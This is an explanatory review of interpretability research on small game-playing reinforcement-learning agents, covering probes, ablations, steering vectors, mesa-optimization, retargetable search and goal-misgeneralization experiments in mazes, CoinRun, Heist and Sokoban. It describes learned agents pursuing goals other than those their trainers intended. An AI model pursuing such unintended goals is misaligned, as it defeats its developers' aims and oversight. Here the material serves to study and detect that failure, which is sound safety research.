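# Interpretability evidence for internal goals and planning in procedurally trained agents

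## The agents, the games and the tools for looking inside them

Interpretability research studies what a trained neural network computes between its input and its output. Some of this research examines small game-playing agents to find out whether an agent that reaches the cheese in a maze, or solves a box-pushing puzzle, represents a goal and plans a way towards it, or only reacts to what it sees. A simulated mouse might store the cheese's location and plan a route to it, or it might have learned a few hundred local habits, such as going up when there is a wall on the left and a gap above, that usually lead it to the cheese. It could behave the same way in many mazes in either case.

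In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained maze agents with the cheese always in the top-right corner. When they moved the cheese, they found agents that still ran competently to the corner and ignored it. If an agent stores its goal in an identifiable place, a researcher might be able to detect a wrong goal before it does harm. The researcher might even be able to replace the goal without impairing the agent's skill, which would make the agent a case of retargetable search. An agent made only of habits would have no single place where a researcher could make that change.

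### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Its policy is the rule that turns a situation into an action, usually by giving each available action a probability. A policy can be a simple lookup table or include an explicit search process (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026), so an agent with a policy may or may not plan.

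Reward measures how well things went just now. The value function estimates how well they will go from here on. More exactly, it estimates the return, which is the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

Here R_t is the reward at time t, and γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their puzzle-solving agent with γ = 0.97, a reward of 10 for finishing a level and a reward of −0.1 for each move. Thirty moves before the finish, the 10 adds only about 4 to the return.

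The standard recipe for such agents is actor-critic training. The network produces both a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic), and the training algorithm compares the estimate with what the agent went on to earn. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, write the update to the policy's weights as

(g_t − v) ∇ log π(a_t)

where g_t is the return, v the critic's estimate, and π(a_t) the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. An action that turned out better than the critic expected becomes more likely, and a disappointing one less likely. Goals and plans appear nowhere in the formula.

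The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two families of methods. Model-based methods "learn a model, and use it to derive a controller", where a model predicts what the environment will do next. Model-free methods "learn a controller without learning a model". MuZero, a model-based agent, chooses its moves by running a tree search over its learned model. The maze and puzzle agents that interpretability researchers have examined are model-free, and their designers gave them no simulator of the game and no search routine. But "model-free" describes only the training method, and a network's weights could still come to encode something that works like a model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent trained this way has learned to plan.

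### Generated levels and four games

An agent that practises on a fixed set of levels can memorise them, and the usual remedy is procedural generation, in which a program builds each level at random. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) released sixteen procedurally generated games, the Procgen Benchmark, and measured how much variety an agent needs. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents overfitted badly to the small sets, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. In another experiment, agents met the same levels in the same order every time. They became competent at the first several, but tests on randomly drawn levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

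An agent that plays well on new levels can't be relying on a memorised route, but it could still be relying on general-purpose habits. Even perfect play by a procedurally trained agent therefore doesn't show whether it has internal goals or plans.

In Procgen Maze, the player is a mouse and the only reward is a piece of cheese. The generator builds mazes from 3×3 to 25×25 squares with no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. A wrong turn only delays the mouse. Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen networks on an altered version in which the cheese for network n was somewhere in the n×n squares at the top right. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) mainly studied the fifth network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*.

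Heist, also from Procgen, is a maze game in which the player must steal a gem that sits behind coloured locks. Each lock opens only after the player has collected the key of its colour. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a write-up of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, studies an agent on levels with up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red. The right target therefore changes several times within a level, which never happens in Maze.

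Craftax (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) is a far bigger game, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft with nine generated floors. The player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, sleeps and fights 19 kinds of creature. Reward comes mostly from 65 achievements, each counted once per episode (one playthrough) and worth 1 point for the basic ones and up to 8 for the hardest. The designers first tried giving 1 point for every achievement, but agents learned to avoid the dungeons because they tended to die there quickly. One of the designers, who knew the rules thoroughly, needed about five hours of play to reach a perfect run. In November 2025, *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) still put the best agent's average at 18% of the maximum reward. If a Craftax agent turns out to have no internal plan, the reason may only be that it does not yet play very well.

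Sokoban is the smallest of these worlds but in one respect the most demanding, because a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. On a grid with an 8×8 playable area, the player must get four boxes onto four targets and can push boxes but not pull them. A box in a corner can't be moved again, so if the corner is not a target, the level is lost, although the player can keep moving until time runs out. Even pushing the nearest box to the nearest target can block the route that another box needs. Sokoban in its general form is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the puzzle. The agents train on Boxoban, a collection of generated levels. Guez and colleagues created its medium and hard sets by filtering levels according to whether earlier agents could solve them.

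### Two networks that keep the shape of the board

A neural network's weights are numbers that training fixes, while its activations are numbers it computes from each new picture of the game. In a convolutional layer, a small block of weights called a kernel slides across a grid and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The sums form a new grid, called a channel, and a layer with many kernels produces many channels. Because each sum draws on nearby cells, the top-left part of a channel responds mainly to the top-left part of the picture. This match is looser deeper in the network, where each cell depends on a wide area of the picture, but it remains usable. If a channel has a bright spot where the cheese is, a person can see it, move the cheese and check whether the spot follows.

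The maze network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters (weights). It receives the whole maze as a 64×64 colour image. About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels of 16×16 cells, or 32,768 numbers in all. Each cell is about as wide as one and a half squares of the 25×25 game grid. The network has no memory, so it computes each move from the current image alone and has to recompute any route at every step.

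The Sokoban network does have a memory. Guez and colleagues introduced its design under the name Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent network: it carries a block of stored numbers from one step to the next, and learned gates control what it keeps, what it overwrites and what it passes on. A ConvLSTM does the same with convolutions, so its memory is itself a stack of grids. The version that researchers have studied most is DRC(3,3), where the first 3 is the number of ConvLSTM layers and the second is the number of times the whole stack runs before each move. If f stands for one run through the stack, i_t for the encoded picture of the board and s for the memory, then

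s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

Each run through the layers is called a tick. With three layers and three ticks, the network performs nine layers of computation in sequence for every move, and its memory at the end of one move is the starting point for the next. If the network forms plans, it could carry a partly finished one over to the next move and improve it.

Every ConvLSTM layer has 32 channels, and each channel has one cell per square of the board, an even closer match than in the maze network. The kernels span only 3×3 cells, so convolutions alone would spread information one square at a time. Guez and colleagues therefore added a shortcut that summarises each channel over the whole board and feeds the summary back in at every position. They also connected the last layer's output to the first layer's input at the next tick. The network flattens the grids into a list only at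 the end, where a dense layer converts them into action probabilities and a value estimate. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained has 1.29 million parameters. Their layer sizes imply that nearly two thirds are in the final dense layer, which leaves about 446,000 for the recurrent core, where planning would have to happen.

The two main groups of Sokoban researchers studied separately trained copies of the agent. Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million steps on a symbolic board, with seven values for each square. Taufeeque and colleagues trained theirs for two billion steps on tiny images with one pixel per square. The same channel number does not refer to the same channel in both networks, so the groups' findings have to be compared by what the channels do.

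The Heist agent's network resembles the maze network but has five convolutional layers instead of 15, and it learned the game only with an unlimited supply of generated levels. The Craftax agent in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with about 5 million parameters and a buffer of past observations. It receives each symbolic observation as a flat list of 8,268 numbers, so a researcher cannot simply look for a bright spot on a map.

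### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read one chosen fact from a network's activations. The network itself stays as it was. Bush and colleagues, for instance, wanted to know whether the Sokoban agent represents where it will push boxes later on. For any square, they took the 32 activations at the matching position in one layer and asked the probe to choose among five answers: the next box to leave this square will go up, down, left or right, or no box will ever leave it again. The probe multiplies the activations g by a list of 32 weights for each answer k,

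l_k = w_k · g

and picks the answer with the highest score. That makes 160 weights in total. With so few, the probe can hardly solve Sokoban by itself, and if it predicts well, most of the work must have happened in its input.

A probe can learn some facts from the board alone, without using the agent's activations, such as that a box in a corner will never leave it. Bush and colleagues therefore also trained baseline probes on the raw observation, and counted a probe's accuracy as evidence only to the extent that it exceeded the baseline's. In Sokoban, the probes beat the baseline by a wide margin. In the Craftax study, probes predicted the agent's likely goals with high accuracy, but the baseline probes did about as well. The sensible next task is often obvious from what the player can see and what it carries, and the probes found nothing that wasn't already in the observation.

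Most squares on a Sokoban board are never involved in a box move, so a probe that always answers "never" would have high accuracy. Both Sokoban groups instead report F1 scores, which are high only when the probe finds most of the cases it should and raises few false alarms.

Even a probe that beats its baseline shows only that the information is present. The network may compute a fact without using it, or it may use something else that correlates with that fact. For example, one of Taufeeque and colleagues' probes predicted which way the agent would next step off each square, with an F1 score of 72 out of 100. When they changed the activations so that the probe would give a different answer, the agent's action changed to match in about 7% of cases.

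### Changing activations and watching the behaviour

A causal intervention changes something inside the network during a run to see whether behaviour depends on it. The crudest kind is ablation, which removes a component, usually by setting its activations to zero. Mini's team describes an early case in a post also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. They had noticed that channel 55 had positive values at the cheese and negative values elsewhere. Zeroing it made the mouse slightly less drawn to cheese and had no other visible effect.

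An all-zero channel may never occur in normal play, so zeroing a channel may break the network for that reason alone. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, used a gentler version on the Sokoban agent. To remove only a channel's memory, they zeroed what it had stored from the previous step, then let the network recompute the channel from the current board. For comparison, they did the same to randomly chosen sets with the same number of channels.

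Resampling replaces some of the network's activations on one input with those from a second input, rather than with zeros. Suppose a group of channels carries only the location of the cheese. Replacing their values with those from a different maze should not change the mouse's behaviour if the cheese is in the same place, but should change it if the cheese is elsewhere. Mini and colleagues ran both tests. The first is needed because any disturbance to the network could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the cheese's location.

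A steering vector is a difference between two sets of activations that a researcher adds or subtracts to shift behaviour. The team's post gives the example of a toy network with two activations. With cheese in the maze they are (1, 3), and without it (0, 2), so the "cheese vector" is (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). If the mouse later stands somewhere that produces (4, 6), subtracting the vector gives (3, 5), and the network continues its computation from those values. At the starting square, where the team measured the vector, the subtraction just restores the no-cheese activations and so proves little. The more informative test was applying the same vector at every other square, where subtracting it doesn't simply restore the no-cheese activations. The team also tried adding random numbers of similar size, which made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent, so disturbing the activations does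 not by itself explain a clean change of direction.

A probe can also supply a steering vector. The weights w_k for "a box will leave this square to the right" define a direction in activation space. Bush and colleagues added such directions to the agent's memory at chosen squares to see whether the agent would push the box that way.

Failed interventions are harder to interpret than successful ones. The network may hold the same information in several places, so it can still use the other copies after one is edited. The test may also include moments when the information is irrelevant. The 2025 Sokoban paper notes that channels for the agent's own movement matter only while it is not pushing a box, and that its tests did not exclude moments when it was pushing one. Successful interventions can mislead if they use values the network rarely produces. In the Heist study, most of the edits that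 redirected the agent by setting a single location in a channel needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of those the network normally produces. Such an edit shows that the network can respond this way, but not whether the agent ever relies on that response without intervention.

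## What would count as a plan, a search and a changeable goal

An edit that sends the mouse somewhere new might have changed its goal, its route, or only its tendency to turn left. To tell these apart, researchers must first define what each would look like inside a network. They have proposed several sets of definitions for different purposes, and an agent can meet one set but not another.

### Optimizers inside networks

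Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced much of the vocabulary for internal goals in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through possible weights for ones that earn more reward. If training produces a network that is also an optimizer, the network is a mesa-optimizer. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because the network sits one level below the training process.) Its mesa-objective is the objective its search uses to score options. Programmers choose the reward but not the mesa-objective, so the two may differ.

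The definition depends on a system's mechanism, not its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm, and its designer did the optimizing. Hubinger and colleagues call the goal an observer would infer from a system's behaviour its behavioural objective. Even a bottle cap has one, if only to behave like a bottle cap, but a system has a mesa-objective only if it runs a search that uses that objective.

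Their example of a mismatch is a maze agent rewarded for reaching doors, which are all red during training. The agent may learn to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door and a red object that isn't a door. Langosco and colleagues' corner-seeking maze agents look like a real case, but a habit of heading up and to the right would produce the same behaviour. Goal misgeneralization can therefore happen in an agent with no internal goal.

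Why would training produce a search in the first place? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose an environment has N kinds of level, each needing its own policy, and training has a total of P units of effort to spend. Building a network that can do x units of searching for itself costs f(x). Training spreads the rest over the N kinds of level as ready-made habits, so each level benefits from

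(P − f(x))/N + x

The best x is the point where f′(x) = N, so training should add searching ability until one more unit takes N units of training. If f(x) = x² and P = 100, the best x is 1 when N is 2 and 5 when N is 10, so more variety favours more search. Procedural generation supplies plenty of variety, but game agents may be weaker candidates for search than this suggests, because the model assumes that a policy for one kind of level is useless for the others. In generated mazes, some habits, such as turning round at a dead end, are useful in every level.

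The same paper lists other influences. A general path-finding procedure takes less space to write down than every turn of a long maze, so a training process that favours compact solutions may favour search. Limits on computing time instead favour habits that work without searching. Memory makes searching easier, since a network can store intermediate results and continue later. On these grounds, the Sokoban network is more likely to search than the maze network, which has no memory.

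None of this makes a mesa-optimizer easy to recognise. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define". *Searching for Search* (2022) goes further and argues that we don't really know what search is either, because the possible search algorithms are far more varied than the textbook ones. The requirement of an explicit objective is also slippery. Take a number x, start with a rough guess y, and keep replacing y with

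y(1.5 − xy²/2)

The guesses converge on 1/√x. With x = 4 and a first guess of 0.4, the next two are 0.472 and 0.498, approaching 0.5. This is an optimization procedure because each step reduces an error, but no step computes that error. A network might improve a route in the same way, using update steps that contain the goal implicitly, and a researcher would then find no goal to swap. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

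### Retargeting the search

If a network does contain a search with an explicit objective, perhaps people could simply replace the objective. The alignment researcher John Wentworth called this strategy "Just Retarget the Search" in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) and based it on two assumptions. The first is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that very different learners tend to arrive at similar concepts. An AI system would then have an internal concept for something people would want it to pursue, such as what its user intends. The second assumption is that the system develops a general-purpose internal search.

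If a network contained both a representation of a concept and a search process, a researcher would locate both, then rewire the search, or set its input, so that it aims at the concept. In a maze agent, the researcher would find how the network represents a location, find the part that searches for paths, and give that part a new location as its target.

If retargeting worked, it would eliminate what Hubinger and colleagues call the inner alignment problem, the gap between the mesa-objective and the objective used in training. The outer alignment problem of choosing an objective that captures what people want would remain. Wentworth expected that researchers would probably have to build the target from the network's own concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and that they might have to retarget repeatedly during training, while the search was still only partly formed. He did not think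 the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

The assumption about concepts is relatively easy to meet in small game agents, because a square on a board is much easier to specify than human intentions. These agents are mainly useful for testing the assumption about search.

Wentworth's follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022), defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in any of a fairly broad range of goals and returns a plan that achieves it. He was answering the many readers who took "search" to mean listing candidate plans and discarding the bad ones, which he calls "babble and prune", and who objected that this is hopelessly inefficient. General-purpose search doesn't have to look at whole plans one at a time. Someone planning a trip to the grocery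 store may first look for a free hour in the calendar, then choose a shop near wherever they will be at that hour, and never consider most of the possible trips.

Wentworth's main argument for retargetability is that problems break into smaller problems of the same kind. A program that plans a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle works out routes to places in between, such as Sacramento, and can use the same procedure for each if the procedure takes the destination as an input. Training might then favor a search that accepts many goals, even if the agent's final goal never changes. This argument is stronger for Heist, where the agent has to fetch several keys before it can reach the gem, and for Sokoban, where it has four boxes to deliver. It is weaker for Procgen Maze, where the mouse only has to reach the cheese, although the mouse too could break a long route into stages.

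Some commenters thought the definition too loose. Oliver Sourbut pointed out that it seems to include matrix inversion for least-squares problems, a fixed calculation that returns the best-fitting answer for the given data. Sourbut would keep the word "search" for algorithms that weigh proposals. TurnTrout suggested "general-purpose planning" instead, but Wentworth wanted readers to think of classic search algorithms, which he considers very unlike babble and prune. An experimenter using Wentworth's definition would only have to find an internal process that turns goals into good plans, whereas Sourbut would also want to see it weigh alternatives.

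### Definitions for game-playing agents

The Sokoban researchers needed definitions that they could check against activations. Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. This is a very weak condition by itself, since any agent that goes on to act will have such a sequence. More depends on what they call a causally represented plan. Let z_t be the network's internal state now, s_k a possible situation at a later time k, and m a simple model such as a linear probe. The network represents its plan if m can read off the later action a_k with enough accuracy:

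a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k)

The representation is causal if, when a researcher changes z_t so that m gives a different action, the agent goes on to take that action.

They define search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the plan with the highest value. The plans can be fragments, and the agent can evaluate them with rough heuristics instead of an exact simulation of the game. But the network has to represent competing plans and choose among them.

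Bush and colleagues started from definitions written for model-based agents such as MuZero. Those definitions would rule out any model-free agent, so they dropped the requirement for an explicit model and accepted any method of predicting consequences. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

They tested the first condition with probes and the third with interventions. For evaluation, they relied on examples they describe as qualitative. In one, the decoded plan first follows a tempting route that turns out to be infeasible, then switches to a longer one. Evaluation would explain the switch, but a half-formed plan might also gradually become workable without anything scoring it. Evaluation is the hardest of the three conditions to establish from outside, because a probe shows how the plan changes but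 not why.

Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search requires the agent to hold rival plans and choose among them, which Bush and colleagues' conditions don't require. Neither group requires a goal that a researcher could replace.

### Five mice in one maze

A 3×3 maze is enough to show how the definitions differ. The mouse starts in the bottom-left square, and the path forks after one step up. The moves up, up, right, right lead to the top-right corner, where the cheese has always been in training. The moves up, right, right, down lead to the bottom-right corner, and one more step left leads to a dead end. Five mice could all reach the cheese in four moves by different means.

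The wall-follower keeps the wall on its left and walks until it happens to reach the cheese. The recaller matches the maze to a similar one from training, copies the stored route into its memory and follows it. The redrafter drafts a route to the top-right corner ignoring the walls, predicts where it would get stuck, and revises the route until it works. The corner-searcher extends routes along both branches and picks the one that ends furthest up and to the right, a preference spread throughout its weights. The cheese-searcher also explores both branches, but it picks the route that ends at a location stored in a separate part of its memory, which it sets by looking for the cheese.

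| Mouse | Causally represented plan | Bush and colleagues' three conditions | Search, as Taufeeque and colleagues define it | Separate goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-follower | no | no | no | no |
| Recaller | yes | no, never evaluates | no | no |
| Redrafter | yes | yes | doubtful | no |
| Corner-searcher | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cheese-searcher | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The redrafter is a doubtful case because it holds only one route at a time. Its successive drafts might count as several plans, but it never compares their values. The cheese-searcher is clearly a mesa-optimizer. Whether the corner-searcher is one depends on whether a preference spread through the weights counts as an explicit objective.

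If the cheese is moved to the bottom-right corner, the cheese-searcher gets there in four moves. The corner-searcher runs to the top right and finds nothing. The wall-follower also goes to the top right, but then turns round, keeps following the wall, and reaches the cheese after ten moves. Judging the mice by whether they found the moved cheese would therefore rank them wrongly, because the mouse with the simplest internal workings does better than one that really does search.

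In Sokoban, a real agent seems to meet one definition but not another. Taufeeque and colleagues found a causally represented plan in their agent but no sign that it compared the values of competing plans, and they concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search in their sense. Bush and colleagues studied a separately trained copy and described its planning as a form of search. Part of this disagreement is about what "search" means. The 2025 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues also discusses whether the agent is a mesa-optimizer, which depends on a closer look at its weights.

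### Would training produce a retargetable search?

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, called retargetable search a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with only weak arguments behind it. He also thought that training would favour methods that need less computation. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't examine 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might examine ten, or even a million, but then most of its skill lies in generating good candidates. A mouse that only generates routes leading up and to the right won't reach the bottom-left corner, even if its goal is moved there.

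Wentworth replied that search doesn't have to mean brute force, and gave A* as an example. A* is a standard path-finding algorithm that adds the length of each partial route to an estimate of the distance still to go, called a heuristic, and extends the route with the lowest total. A good heuristic avoids most of the search. Shah, who also had A* in mind, argued that retargeting it requires changing the heuristic as well as the goal, and that powerful heuristics are likely to be highly specialised.

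Wentworth's answer was that a general searcher can generate heuristics for new goals. One way is relaxation: drop some of the problem's constraints, solve the easier problem, and use its solution as a guide to the hard one. In a maze without walls the shortest route is a straight line, which gives the estimate

h = √((x − x_g)² + (y − y_g)²)

where (x, y) is the mouse's position and (x_g, y_g) the goal's. The goal enters the formula as an input, so a new goal brings its own heuristic with it. Other heuristics depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. For someone with a full calendar, finding a free hour first is a good way to plan a shopping trip, a workout or an evening at the cinema.

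Heuristics for new goals can therefore be easy to obtain, but they may be poor. In a winding maze, the only route to the cheese may start by leading away from it, which makes straight-line distance a poor guide. A trained network could have much better heuristics, and these may be the specialised kind that Shah had in mind.

Shah then asked which of two designs Wentworth was imagining. A network might contain a search subroutine that it calls for one subgoal after another, or the whole network might be a single search for a single goal. Shah saw no reason why training wouldn't fill the second kind of search with shortcuts that serve only that goal. Wentworth mostly meant the subroutine. He would change only the "outermost call", which sets the overall goal, and leave the network free to pick its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained network could be built like this, but still expected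 real systems to be closely tuned to their training domains, with search in a minor role.

Ivan Vendrov, who had earlier argued that training does not select for inner search, found the point about relaxation persuasive. But in his comment on johnswentworth's follow-up, he rejected the argument from compactness. He noted that training often penalises large weights, and that a network with small weights doesn't necessarily have a short description. He also thought that breaking problems into subproblems was an advantage only for recurrent networks. If he is right, this advantage would favour a reusable search in the recurrent Sokoban agent but not in the maze agent.

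A commenter on the original proposal used Stockfish, a chess engine that combines a search with a lot of specialised knowledge about winning, to argue against retargeting. The search could in principle be directed at another goal, such as keeping as many pawns as possible until the end of the game. (The comment's own wording is to maximise the most pawns you ever have, which is trivial because a player starts with eight and can never gain one.) But the heuristics for judging whether a move helps to win and the tables of solved endgames would be no use, so Stockfish would do badly at the new goal. The commenter expected such heuristics to multiply a system's speed rather than add to it, so a general searcher without them couldn't compete.

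Others in the thread replied that the systems people worry about most will be general rather than highly specialised, and that a general system might pursue a new goal inefficiently but still well enough. Another reply was that finding a search and reading its target would be valuable even if nobody could change the target, since developers could stop a bad training run early and start again. The Stockfish example shows that an agent can lose skill when it is redirected, so researchers experimenting on small agents have to measure both whether the agent pursues the new goal and how well it does so.

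### Four tests

These definitions and objections suggest four questions to ask about any of the game agents. The questions are a working synthesis, not an agreed standard in the field, and an agent may pass some only in part.

1. Does the agent hold its goal separately from the machinery that pursues it? The cheese-searcher does and the corner-searcher doesn't. Good evidence would be a set of activations that tracks the goal, can take different values while the rest of the network stays the same, and carries little else. A probe that can read the goal isn't enough by itself.

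2. Does changing the goal alone redirect behaviour? Editing a plan is not the same as editing a goal. A researcher who overwrites the recaller's "up, up, right, right" with another route can steer it anywhere, but has to supply the route. A researcher who gives the cheese-searcher a new location leaves it to find the way. An edit that simply makes the agent more inclined to turn left would fail this test too, even if left happened to be the right way to go.

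3. Does competence survive for distant or untrained goals? An agent may go to a new target one square off its usual path and get lost on the way to one across the board. The fair comparison is with the same agent when the real object is in the new place, since a mouse that can't reach cheese in the bottom-left corner without any edit can hardly do better with one. Mini and colleagues' attempts to move the maze agent's target allow this kind of comparison.

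4. Does the agent generate alternatives and compare them? Here a researcher would look for at least two candidate plans in the network, or fragments of plans, and for something that scores them. Changing a score should change which candidate wins. A plan that improves over time is weaker evidence, since the redrafter's would improve as well.

Retargetable search, meaning search that takes its goal from a separate internal variable, requires all four. An agent could pass the first three and fail the fourth, for example by using one fixed calculation to turn any location into a good route. Sourbut wouldn't call that a search, and the agent wouldn't be a mesa-optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define one. It would still serve Wentworth's purpose equally well, because someone could give the agent a new goal and expect the agent to reach it.

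## What behaviour alone shows: wrong goals, thinking time and pacing

Researchers can learn a good deal about an agent without examining the inside of its network. They can move the reward, swap one object for another, or give the agent extra time before its first move, and see how its behaviour changes.

### Coins, corners and keys

In CoinRun, a Procgen platform game, a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but mostly ignored the coin.

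An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it, so the researchers also measured how often an agent collects an invisible coin. The trained agents collected the visible coin more often than that, so it still had some influence on them. Agents missed the coin far less often when it was placed randomly in 2% of the training levels. The maze agents needed more variety in training, and kept using the corner as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

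They also adapted Heist so that each chest the player opens earns a reward and uses up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which were displayed in the corner of the screen. The agent seems to have been attracted to pictures of keys without understanding what keys are for.

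The CoinRun agent runs to the end of the level, but its goal might be to reach the wall or just to move right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. The critic's estimate of future reward, however, peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to that estimate.

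The actor and the critic share most of their layers and were trained on the same levels, yet the actor came to favour moving right, the critic came to favour the wall, and neither favoured the coin. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimate would therefore get it wrong.

### Colour, shape and chance

Langosco and colleagues also trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests that it had learned to look for the colour rather than the shape.

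Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that shrinking the picture to the 64×64 pixels the agent sees made lines disappear about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. So they drew cleaner objects, used 5×5 mazes without dead ends, and cut the time for a training run from 40 GPU hours to 40 minutes, which let them train over 1,000 agents. The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's initial weights and the levels it trains on.

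Most of these agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as before. But when the line was green, many chose the line and others chose the gem. The network receives an image as three grids of brightness, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by looking for red, green or both, and all three strategies earn the same reward. An agent that looks for green will pursue a green line about as readily as a yellow one and barely respond to a red one.

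To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Their preference between the lines accounted for just over half of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line (R² = 0.56). Much of what looked like a preference for colour or shape was thus an arbitrary choice of colour grid, which could change from one training run to the next. But this doesn't explain every agent's behaviour. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which is inconsistent with only looking for green.

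A later experiment found that shape usually mattered more. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach one kind of object, or first one kind and then another. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, some with colours and shapes that no agent had trained on. To see whether an agent's choices were consistent, they gave each object a score s and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

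P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

No set of scores would fit an agent that chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the rest. The agents also kept some of their attraction to the first object after training on the second, even when the two shared no features.

Nothing in the training required such consistent preferences, so they are evidence about how these agents generalise. But they don't show that an agent stores a ranking of goals. A network would choose just as consistently if its early layers responded more strongly to crosses than to rings and it moved towards whatever produced the strongest response.

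### Cheese or corner

Mini and colleagues mainly studied a maze agent trained with cheese only in the 5×5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the top-right corner. The two routes usually start out the same and split at what the researchers call the decision square. The researchers ran the agent once in each of 10,000 sampled mazes, then discarded the mazes that had no decision square or had cheese in the top-right 5×5 region. In the remaining 5,239 runs, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, which is therefore the accuracy of always predicting that it will.

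The researchers tried eleven measurements of the maze and settled on three:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of such measurements into a probability, correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 82.4% of the mazes held back for testing. This cut the share of wrong predictions from 28.6% to 17.6%. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of the three distances was larger.

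The third measurement, straight-line distance to the cheese, helped to predict the outcome even when the regression already included the number of steps. This is odd because only the number of steps should matter to an efficient mouse, and cheese two squares away through a wall may be thirty steps away on foot. Mini and colleagues concluded that the pursuit of cheese is "perceptually activated", meaning that cheese attracts the mouse more when it is close by in the picture.

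This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Leaving out the straight-line distance to the cheese lowers the accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. The measurements are also strongly correlated, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. Mini and colleagues report that the effect of straight-line distance kept the same sign across repeated regressions, but their tables give it a weight of −0.516 in the regression with three measurements and +0.523 in an earlier one with six. They also ran the regression on thirteen networks with different training regions for the cheese. The weight for the number of steps was negative in all thirteen, while the weight for straight-line distance was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. The researchers say they are confident that the number of steps matters and more cautious about straight-line distance.

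Mini and colleagues infer that the agent has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. If the agent simply went for the cheese at random 71.4% of the time, no measurement of the maze would help predict when. The measurements do help, so something about the maze must influence the choice. In their earlier post, they add that these goals are richer than "get cheese" and "go to the top right", since the mouse sometimes does neither. The regression reveals little about those other destinations, because it treats every run that misses the cheese as the same outcome.

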